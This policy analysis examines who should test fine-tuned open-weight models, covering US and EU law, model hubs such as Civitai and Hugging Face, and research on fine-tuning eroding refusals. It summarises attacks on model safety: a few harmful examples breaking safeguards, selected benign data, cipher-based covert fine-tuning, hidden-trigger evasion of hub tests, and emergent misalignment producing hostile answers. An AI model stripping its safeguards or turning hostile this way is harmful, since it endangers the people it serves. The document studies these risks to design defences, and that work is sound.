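Fine-tuners could also do more themselves if the original developer gave them better tools. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers provide or recommend tests for modified models, in addition to the documentation that the EU AI Act already requires. A developer could publish a set of harmful requests, a program to score the answers, and the results for its own model. It could also include example refusals that fine-tuners could use to repair a model whose safety behaviour has weakened.

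The cost per user would be small. Suppose Google spent $100,000 on such a kit for its open models, which have 82,506 derivatives on Hugging Face. If only one in ten used it, the kit would cost about $12 per derivative. A small firm would struggle to write even a mediocre test for that price. However, a public test loses value over time because people can train a model to pass it, deliberately or not.

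Developers could also measure how well their own models keep their safety behaviour after fine-tuning, and publish the results. This would reduce the unfairness of blaming a fine-tuner whose model happened to be fragile. *TamperBench* (2026) provides shared software for such tests and compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of modification. A model card could then state how much more often the model complied with harmful requests after a standard, harmless fine-tuning job, so that a small firm could choose a sturdier model before it started.

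Few developers currently test their models against hostile fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported doing so. The tests aren't yet standard, and results can vary widely between set-ups, so a legal duty to run them would need an agreed method. But a developer with the money to train a leading model can afford to test it by fine-tuning it a few dozen times.

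### California's SB 1047 and unforeseeable changes

California came close to making original developers responsible for other people's fine-tuning. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune one of these models would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer's duties would have extended to it.

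Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm from the model and its derivatives. The $10 million line was about 700,000 times the price of the office assistant's training job, so practically every small fine-tuner would have fallen below it. The assistant's model would have been too small for the bill in any case, since training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

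Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Fine-tuners make that kind of model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had argued in *Fortune* that August that developers could not predict every use of their models.

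Li is right that uses are hard to predict, and modifications are at least as hard. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the improvements made after training raised a model's test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A model that seems harmless at release may become dangerous when someone combines it with a technique nobody had thought of. The developer cannot then recall the copies, and people download the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

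SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, which doesn't mean foreseeing each change. A developer can predict that some people will remove a popular model's refusals, as they did with Llama 2, so it can test the model with the refusals already gone and leave a margin for later improvements. If testing suggests that a modified version could help someone build a chemical weapon, the developer doesn't need to know who will modify the model, or how, to see that it shouldn't publish the weights.

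SB 1047 left out everyday harms, such as unfair ranking of job applicants, which the original developer would struggle to anticipate. That developer can reasonably be held responsible for a model's dangerous knowledge and for safety behaviour that breaks too easily, but someone closer to the product has to check for other harms.

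## The case for placing duties on model hubs and fine-tuning services

People who publish fine-tuned models mostly use a few websites, and people without suitable hardware can pay one of a few companies to run the training. Like the original developers, these businesses are few enough for a regulator to inspect, and they also handle the fine-tuned models.

Hubs and fine-tuning services can catch different problems, because a hub rarely has access to the training data and a fine-tuning service handles only the models it trains. If the four-person company uses a fine-tuning service and never publishes the office assistant, only that service could catch a problem. If a hobbyist trains an adapter on a gaming computer and uploads it to Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models, no fine-tuning service is involved and only the hub could catch a problem.

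### What hubs and services check

According to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, Hugging Face bans sexual content that involves minors or was made without consent. The policy, as captured in August 2026, also requires users, before they upload a model, to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk of someone using it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can delete models and close accounts. Users who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

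Hugging Face relies partly on its users to find violations. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a feature for flagging models, and in a reply quoted in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company encouraged people to report offending content. Uploaders decide whether to include a model card and whether to "gate" a model, which requires downloaders to share their contact details and accept conditions first.

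Hugging Face offers one kind of safety check. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, a partner company called Protect AI scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. The scan protects the downloader's computer but doesn't test whether the model will explain how to build a bomb.

Practice can fall far short of the rules. The watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

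Fine-tuning services can check earlier. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it ran customers' training data through automated moderation. A service that trains open-weight models could do the same, but moderation would flag nothing in 40,000 emails about leave and train fares. To catch accidental damage, the service would also have to test the adapter. It already has the original model and the computers to run the test, and a $5 test would add about a third to the company's $14.40 bill.

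Neither check would reliably stop an attacker. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, using training examples that each looked harmless.

### Models of real people on Civitai

The best evidence for regulating hubs concerns image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined all 34,439 Civitai models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

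The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that about 2,080 were meant to depict a real person. Of these, 96% depicted women, and about nine in ten were on Civitai. For ethical reasons, they generated no images, so they counted tools for making deepfakes and can't say how often people used them to make sexual images.

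Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found a similar total using Civitai's own data, in which 33,804 adapters, about 15% of those on the site, carried a "person of interest" flag. Civitai therefore already had a list of models to review. It could also have started with a few accounts, since Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models.

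Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its site, but users could still upload a model capable of making them as long as the sample images were not sexual. The site had more success when it tried to block the models themselves. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors.

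Civitai also ran a marketplace where users offered rewards for models or images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests and found that 323 were for depictions of real people, some of them explicit despite the site's rules. Users paid in "Buzz", a virtual currency priced at 1,000 to the dollar. A hub that runs such a market has a weaker claim to be a neutral host for other people's files.

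### Pressure from payment companies and lawmakers

In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped users earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. The site then lost card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, it announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person. *Policy Update* (2025), an online copy of the announcement, says Civitai had to make the change that week to continue talks with new payment partners.

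Civitai also cited new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025 (Rosenfeld and Myers, 2025, *2025 Take It Down Act*). The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms it covers have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*. But an adapter is a file of numbers and contains no images, so a hub could probably obey the removal rule and keep hosting the adapter.

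Payment companies got Civitai to delete at least 50,000 models within weeks, which its own rules had not achieved in two and a half years. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and had built a separate website where people could look them up.

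### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act governs businesses that store or share other people's content, including model hubs. Their duties depend on the type of service and increase with its size. Under the Act, a business is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

| Duty | Applies to | Micro and small enterprises |
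|---|---|---|
| Let anyone report illegal content, and act on reports promptly | All hosting services | Covered |
| Give uploaders reasons for removing their content | All hosting services | Covered |
| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | All hosting services | Covered |
| Publish a yearly report on moderation | Nearly all online intermediaries | Exempt |
| Handle complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement | Platforms that share content with the public | Exempt |
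| Suspend users who often post clearly illegal content | Platforms that share content with the public | Exempt |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, with yearly audits | Platforms with 45 million or more monthly EU users | Covered if the Commission designates them |

A hub isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The Act also bars governments from requiring hubs to monitor everything they store. A hub doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it investigates voluntarily.

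These duties concern illegal content. The amended AI Act bans AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, which may help people argue that certain adapters are illegal, but a language model that no longer refuses some harmful requests is usually legal to host. A report about such a model would therefore not oblige the hub to act. A law that made hubs test every upload might conflict with the bar on general monitoring, so European lawmakers would probably have to change that bar or draft the new duty carefully.

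The exemption for small businesses also fits hubs poorly, because a company with fewer than 50 staff can serve millions of people. Ghosh and colleagues report that Civitai had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors by November 2024, after raising just over $5 million in venture funding.

Australia has a rule written for hubs. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers any "model distribution platform" that serves Australians, wherever it is based. The platform must require uploaders to minimise the risk of their models generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and must act when it learns of such use. No platform is exempt because of its size, but its scale and reach help determine what action is appropriate. According to eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024), the regulator had proposed further duties for hubs,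 such as assessing which safety features they could build in, but dropped several after feedback that some were disproportionate and infeasible.

eSafety reports that Hugging Face added its requirement for uploaders to its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance with the rule, and that breaches can lead to penalties of up to A$49.5 million. But the new terms also place a duty on small fine-tuners. If the four-person company published its assistant on Hugging Face, it would have to take "appropriate steps" against misuse, and no one would tell it whether those steps were enough.

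### A standard test for every uploaded derivative

A hub could instead do the testing. The process might work as follows:

1. A user uploads a fine-tuned model and names its parent. The hub checks the claim by comparing the weights.
2. The hub runs the new model on a fixed set of requests, with the same settings it used for the original developer's model. It needs to test the original only once.
3. A second model grades the answers, and staff check a sample.
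4. The model's page shows both results, for example "carries out 15% of harmful requests; original model: 2%".
5. The uploader can challenge the result, or repair the model and submit it again.

A fine-tuned model should be compared with the original developer's model as well as its immediate parent. If each of five successive fine-tunes raised the harmful-compliance rate by three percentage points, no single step would look alarming, but the last model would be 15 points worse than the original. The page should also show the actual rates, because a copy of a model that already obeys every harmful request would show no change.

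Han and Takahashi have built something close to such a test. They use 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks to score harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability. Among seven fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the safety score ranged from 6 points better than Meta's safety-trained model to 14 points worse. One version that someone had deliberately altered to remove its refusals scored only 2 points worse. If a hub displayed only this average score, the model would look almost unchanged, so the hub should show the result of each test separately and check that the tests detect known cases like this one.

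The cost depends mainly on how many models the hub tests. About 14% of Hugging Face's models have the text-generation tag. If the same is true of the roughly 2,200 models it adds each day, it adds about 300 language models a day, or roughly 110,000 a year. Testing them all would cost about $550,000 a year at an assumed $5 per test, or $2.2 million at $20, which allows for larger models. Hugging Face could cut this by about half if it tested only models that reached 200 downloads, but the first 200 people to download a model would get no warning.

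Image hubs need a different method. Wagner and Cetinic counted 231,252 models on Civitai after about 26 months, or nearly 300 a day, so the volume is similar. But testing whether an adapter makes sexual images of a real woman would require making those images, and doing the same for a child would generally be a crime. A hub could instead check names, tags and training details, or generate an ordinary portrait and check whether it matches a known person. It would then have to ask the uploader for proof of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest.

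### Objections to relying on hubs

Many models never reach a hub. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some people are learning to make deepfake porn privately as the legal consequences of sharing it grow. Still, losing a large hub seems to reduce sharing. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) found 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities on the forum 4chan over 165 days in 2025, mostly after Civitai's ban took effect. That is about 28 a month, compared with the almost 2,400 that users uploaded to Civitai in December 2024. The comparison is rough, because 4chan is only one of the places people might have gone.

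The gap is larger for business software. The company with the office assistant has no reason to upload its model to a hub, and it could avoid fine-tuning services by buying a graphics card. Duties on hubs would reach models that spread widely but miss many of those that small firms build for clients.

Models can also move from strict hubs to lax ones. 404 Media found 5,000 models on Hugging Face that Civitai had deleted. That is at most a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, but there may be more, since 404 Media could find only the copies listed on the archive site. It traced them using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Hubs could share the hashes of deleted models and block exact copies automatically. Anyone who altered a file slightly would get past the block, but it would at least slow down the archivists, who were uploading models in bulk.

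A more serious worry is that hubs will remove too much. Civitai's ban applies "regardless of context or rating", so it covers satire as well as pornography. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to satirize. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes payment companies as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online, and hobbyists have no obvious way to appeal to them. Publishing a test result is milder than removal, because the model stays available and users can decide for themselves. If a hub removes something, the Digital Services Act entitles the uploader to reasons, but a small hub doesn't have to offer a complaints process.

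Finally, uploaders could cheat by training a model to refuse the published requests and little else, or by uploading a safe version and replacing it after the test. The hub can keep some requests secret, change them regularly and retest whenever the file changes. The test would still miss a model that behaves well until someone types a hidden phrase. But these tricks take deliberate effort, and the test would be most useful to small fine-tuners who have made a model less safe by accident and would want to know.

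## The case for exempting small developers

Some people would exempt small fine-tuners from any special duty to test, register or document their models. Anyone who carelessly hurt someone would still be liable, and existing criminal law would still apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the law already forbids many possible misuses of AI, such as identity theft and sharing child sexual abuse material.

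### Costs, harm and enforcement

The fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small firms. ACT (2026), a trade association that represents small technology companies, cites European Commission estimates that compliance for a single high-risk AI product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. A cost of €200,000 would be half the annual sales of a four-person company with a turnover of €400,000, but about 0.13% of sales for a firm with a turnover of €150 million. The EU has postponed these duties, but ACT points out that the delay doesn't reduce the cost of meeting them.

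This is a strong argument against making small firms follow a full compliance programme, but a much weaker one against making them run a $5 automated test. ACT asks for templates, guidance and other practical tools rather than an exemption, and it welcomed changes that simplify technical documentation and scale quality management to a company's size.

Supporters of an exemption also argue that most fine-tunes are harmless. The evidence is indirect. Most uploaded models are hardly used, and Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm. But a model with only one client can still rank job applicants unfairly, and the tens of thousands of celebrity models on Civitai show that risky fine-tunes can be common within a niche.

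Enforcement would be difficult too. Hugging Face adds roughly 300 language models a day. If an inspector needed two hours for each, a regulator would need 75 inspectors a day to keep up, and they would never see the models that firms sell privately. Many uploaders use pseudonyms or live abroad. The inspectors would probably spend most of their time on people who had registered, who are likely to be more careful. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI development, and they want governments to concentrate their few technical experts on those firms.

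Finally, much of the value of an open model comes from what other people do with it. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, imagines a law that makes artists liable for any harm caused by works derived from their own, so that few artists would publish anything. Howell expects similar rules for AI to discourage developers from releasing models for others to adapt. This is a reason to protect original developers such as Meta or Alibaba, but it does less for those who fine-tune their models. In Howell's other example, a carmaker isn't responsible when a suicide bomber drives its car into a market, but the driver still is.

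Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument fits fine-tuners better. Citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding, they argue that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology often come from many firms finding their own uses for it. They add that heavy paperwork pushes decisions about AI up to senior managers and discourages experiments. They were criticising HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The bill already exempted small businesses, so even lawmakers who wanted broad rules accepted part of the case for exemption.

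### Regulating large companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to companies that meet a test such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think this would work better than a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. A company's spending also changes more slowly than its technology, and rules for companies can cover matters such as staff vetting that aren't specific to any model.

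They count it as an advantage that a high trigger would leave out small developers, but this isn't their main reason for proposing it. They also admit that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no "very good answer" for regulating those models. This gap matters a great deal for small fine-tuners, because they work with models that others have already released. If next year's free models can help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that covers only billion-dollar companies won't apply to the person who fine-tunes one to remove its refusals.

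### Four ways to define a small developer

An exemption needs a cut-off. The table compares four possibilities, with examples from laws and bills.

| Cut-off | Example | What it measures | How to get round it | Risky fine-tunes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Under 750 employees, part of the EU test for a small mid-cap | Capacity to handle paperwork | Use contractors or split the company | One person's deepfake adapter with a large following |
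| Turnover | $500 million a year, in California and New York | Ability to pay | Give the model away or sell it through another company | Free models, and those of well-funded start-ups with few sales |
| Compute | 10²⁶ calculations, in California and New York | Roughly, how capable a model may be | Stop just below the line or divide the training between firms | Short training jobs that remove refusals |
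| Money spent on the modification | $10 million of computing, in SB 1047 | The scale of the change | Divide the job or find cheaper computing | The same short jobs, which may cost under $20 |

All four would almost certainly exempt the makers of GPT-4Chan and Llama 2 Uncensored. Even compute and spending, which roughly indicate what a modification might add to a model's abilities, fail to catch very small fine-tuning jobs that remove a lot of safety behaviour.

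Regulators favor compute as a measure partly because developers can estimate it themselves. The European Commission's AI Office, in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), called it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities but the best available measure for legal certainty. The Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers is based on it. The AI Office estimates compute for large language models as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For the office assistant, that gives 6 × 8 billion × 30 million, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations. The American threshold of 10²⁶ is about 70 million times higher. Deliberately removing the same model's refusals wouldn't require a larger training run.

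The effect of a fixed cut-off also changes over time. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ calculations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A compute threshold therefore covers more models every year unless someone raises it. A spending threshold exempts larger and larger modifications as computing gets cheaper, because $10 million buys more computing.

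Lawmakers can deal with some of the evasion. California and New York combine the revenue of companies under common control. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin argued that existing legal principles would stop people from coordinating several small training runs to stay below that bill's $10 million line. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly expect courts to see through artificial company structures, and think evasion would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. That reasoning doesn't apply to thousands of small firms that hardly anyone is watching.

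### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes the legislature's finding that the law should avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also found that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

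SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used or intends to use at least that much computing power to train the model. The four-person company would therefore have no duties under SB 53 if it spent $14.40 fine-tuning a model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations.

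This wording seems to leave a gap at larger amounts of computation. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ calculations and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the total is above the threshold, but neither company has done enough of the training to count as a frontier developer. A single company that did all the training would be covered.

Frontier developers of any size must publish a short report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test therefore helps companies that train enormous models but don't yet earn much. It makes no difference to ordinary fine-tuners, because the compute test already excludes them.

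New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that legislators had preferred a spending test to a revenue test because most AI developers don't yet have significant revenue. The original Act also treated a model as a frontier model if its maker had used distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Hobbyists often do this, but the spending test would have exempted them.

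In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that dropped the distillation rule and replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), count fine-tuning the same way SB 53 does and take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the Act covers them. That check should take a small firm a few minutes.

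Neither law repeats SB 1047's rule that the original developer must take reasonable care over other people's derivatives of its model. A large developer must still assess catastrophic risks before it releases a frontier model's weights, because both laws count making a model available for modification as deployment. But for models below the frontier, neither the original developer nor the fine-tuner has any duty under these laws.

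### The federal bills

The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, used the same 10²⁶ line and also counted fine-tuning. Its heavier duties would have applied to frontier developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Officials could have raised these thresholds but not lowered them, so extending the duties to smaller developers would have required a new law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could have kept their rules on how people use AI. A small firm selling a hiring tool might therefore have been exempt from the federal law but still subject to state rules on hiring.

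*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress as of early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

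A firm that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model is far from the kind of developer these bills target. The harder case is a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model advanced enough to need approval. If the law counted only the hobbyist's own computing, as SB 53 does, the hobbyist would be exempt. If it counted all the computing used to build the model, a $20 adapter might need a federal licence. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss how the three proposals would treat this case, but the proposals' definitions of a developer will matter more to fine-tuners than the dollar thresholds.

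### When a small firm can't pay for the harm

People who favour an exemption usually rely on ordinary liability to keep small developers careful. The economist Steven Shavell described a weakness in this approach in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or company is "judgment-proof" if it can't afford to pay what a court orders. Since it can't lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent larger harms or to stay out of risky businesses.

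Suppose the four-person company has assets of $50,000 and its assistant could cause $2 million of harm. Without testing, the chance of this harm is 1% a year. Testing and repairing the model would cost $3,000 and reduce the chance to 0.1%.

| | Without testing | With testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to other people | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| Expected loss to the company | $500 | $50 | $450 |

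Testing is well worth $3,000 to society but saves the company only $450, so the company would pay for a $300 test and refuse a $3,000 one. Its incentive to test is one-fortieth of what it should be because its assets are one-fortieth of the value of the harm.

The result changes slightly if the company is liable only when it has been careless. Testing properly would then let it avoid liability and save the full $500. That is still far less than the test's $3,000 cost, and the company would need assets of $300,000 before the test paid for itself. Creditors can often pursue a sole trader's personal savings as well as the business's money, while the owners of a limited company usually risk only what they have put into it.

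The problem disappears when the possible harm is small. If the assistant could cause at most $10,000 of mistaken train-fare claims, the company could pay in full, so it would have the right incentive. Shavell's argument therefore supports special rules for models that could do far more damage than their makers could pay for. It also counts against exemptions based only on a firm's size, because the smallest firms are usually the least able to pay.

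Insurance is one reply. If an insurer covered the whole $2 million and charged only the expected cost, the premium would be $20,000 without testing and $2,000 with it. An insured company would spend $3,000 on testing to save $18,000 in premiums. But a company wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because testing and insurance together cost $5,000, while going without both has an expected cost of only $500. A government or a client would have to require it. The insurer would also need a reliable way to check the testing, and with few past claims to learn from, it might charge harmless developers too much.

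A minimum rule could instead require every fine-tuner to run a basic test before release. An inspector can discover a missing test before anyone gets hurt, so the penalty can be small enough for the company to pay. With a $20,000 fine and a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the expected fine for skipping the test would be $4,000, more than the test costs. With a one-in-fifty chance, it would be only $400. Since regulators could inspect very few fine-tuners, the rule would probably work only where a hub or fine-tuning service automatically checked that the test had been run.

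Lawmakers could also make someone with more money liable. If a client with $10 million in assets had to pay for the harm, it would have good reason to demand the $3,000 test before buying the assistant. This could work well for business software, where the client is easy to find and can write the test into the contract. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter has no such client. The parties with enough money may then be the hub and the original developer. Making the developer pay for harm from a stranger's adapter would create the incentive to withhold weights that Howell warns about.

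## How much safety fine-tuning removes

A duty to test fine-tuned models makes sense only if ordinary fine-tuning removes a worrying amount of safety reasonably often. A model can lose its refusals in three ways. Someone can remove them on purpose, as the makers of Llama 2 Uncensored did. A fine-tuner can overlook harmful material in the training data. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. This last kind of loss matters most for small firms acting in good faith, because they couldn't detect the risk by reading their data. A firm that fine-tuned a model on 40,000 polite emails about leave and train fares, for example, would find nothing harmful in them.

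Deliberately removing a model's safety fine-tuning is cheap and almost completely effective. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 and Mixtral models went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1%. The experiment shows how much safety a model can lose, but it is a poor guide to accidental loss because the experimenters chose the data to remove refusals.

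### Early experiments

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after. Training on just ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. They also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. One pass over this harmless data raised the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from almost zero to 16% for Llama 2.

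The next year, He and colleagues searched public datasets for the harmless examples that would most weaken a model's safety training, choosing those that affected the model in much the same way as harmful ones. After training on 100 of these, Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems, perhaps partly because instructions for doing harm are often written as lists too. A firm would be very unlikely to assemble those 100 examples by chance, so the 70% is close to a worst case.

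In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can cause much broader misbehaviour, which they called "emergent misalignment". They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the training data asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as a security class. A small firm that trains a model on its own old code will include some security flaws, but that code will be a mix of flawed and sound, whereas nearly every answer in this experiment was flawed.

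### Harmful data included by mistake

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found the same kind of spread in a model that reads images as well as text. They built a set of about 1,800 photographs of faces, each with a question and a racially stereotyped answer, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 of them. They then asked the model questions about unrelated photographs, as well as unrelated text-only questions. Another model graded the answers from 0 (fine) to 100 (severely misaligned), and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question.

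The original model averaged 1.4 on the photographs. The fine-tuned one averaged 71 on photographs and 41 on text. A model fine-tuned with a much smaller adapter scored 39 on photographs but only 1.2 on text, so a firm that tested it with text alone would have found nothing wrong. Most public safety tests for language models use only text.

Fraser and colleagues also diluted the harmful examples with harmless ones, and report that a mixture with 10% harmful data still scored 39 on photographs. That result needs confirmation, because the paper gives the same figure, 39.12 with a margin of 1.51, for the small adapter trained only on harmful data. One of the two may be a copying error. They cite separate work in which a small percentage of harmful examples did damage, so a harmful effect is plausible, though its size is uncertain.

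For the four-person company, 10% would mean 4,000 abusive emails out of 40,000, and somebody would probably notice. A firm that trains on scraped forum posts or years of customer complaints could more easily miss that much. An automated filter can catch most openly harmful text, so a small firm can reasonably manage this risk.

### Why safety is easy to overwrite

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

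P(reply) = p(first token) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given the first two) × …

Safety training has its largest effect on the first few words of a reply. It makes the model likely to answer a harmful request with an opening such as "I can't", and a refusal then follows almost automatically. If the reply instead starts with "Sure, here is", the most natural continuation is the harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal to models that had never had safety training, and the models went on to refuse most harmful requests.

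Fine-tuning makes those opening words less likely. Each of the company's 40,000 training emails begins with an answer rather than a refusal, so every example raises the probability that the model will start to answer. The model uses the same weights for harmful requests, so some of this change carries over to them.

Fine-tuning can make refusals disappear suddenly. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose a harmful request leaves only two likely openings, "I", which begins a refusal, with a probability of 98%, and "Sure" with 2%. The odds are 49 to 1 and the difference in scores is about 3.9. If fine-tuning narrows the difference by 2, the model still opens with "I" 87% of the time. Narrowing it by another 2 lowers that to 47%, a drop of 40 percentage points compared with 11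 the first time.

In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this difference between "I" and "Sure" as a quick measure of a model's safety. They found that harmful training raised the score for "Sure" even when the training answers began with "I can help", so the model was learning more than a particular opening word.

Many fine-tuned models keep their refusals, so training on answers to ordinary questions can't be enough to remove them. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) think the damage depends on how much the replies in the training data differ from those the model would have given. The original model already answers questions about train fares, so training on an email about train fares changes little. If the model would have refused a harmless question and the data contains a helpful answer, training pushes it from refusing towards answering, and that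 push may spread to harmful requests.

To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, which made Llama 3.1 8B refuse many of them, and then trained the model to give the original harmless answers. With four keywords at the end of each instruction, the model at first refused 94% of the instructions, and after training it complied with only 5% of 520 harmful requests. With the same keywords scattered through the text, it at first refused 91%, and after training it complied with 69% of the harmful requests. They argue that a model can learn to ignore odd words at the end of an instruction and keep its refusals, but can't do that when the words might be anywhere, so it learns to refuse less in general. With a single scattered keyword, the model at first refused 33% of the instructions, and after training it complied with only 11% of the harmful requests.

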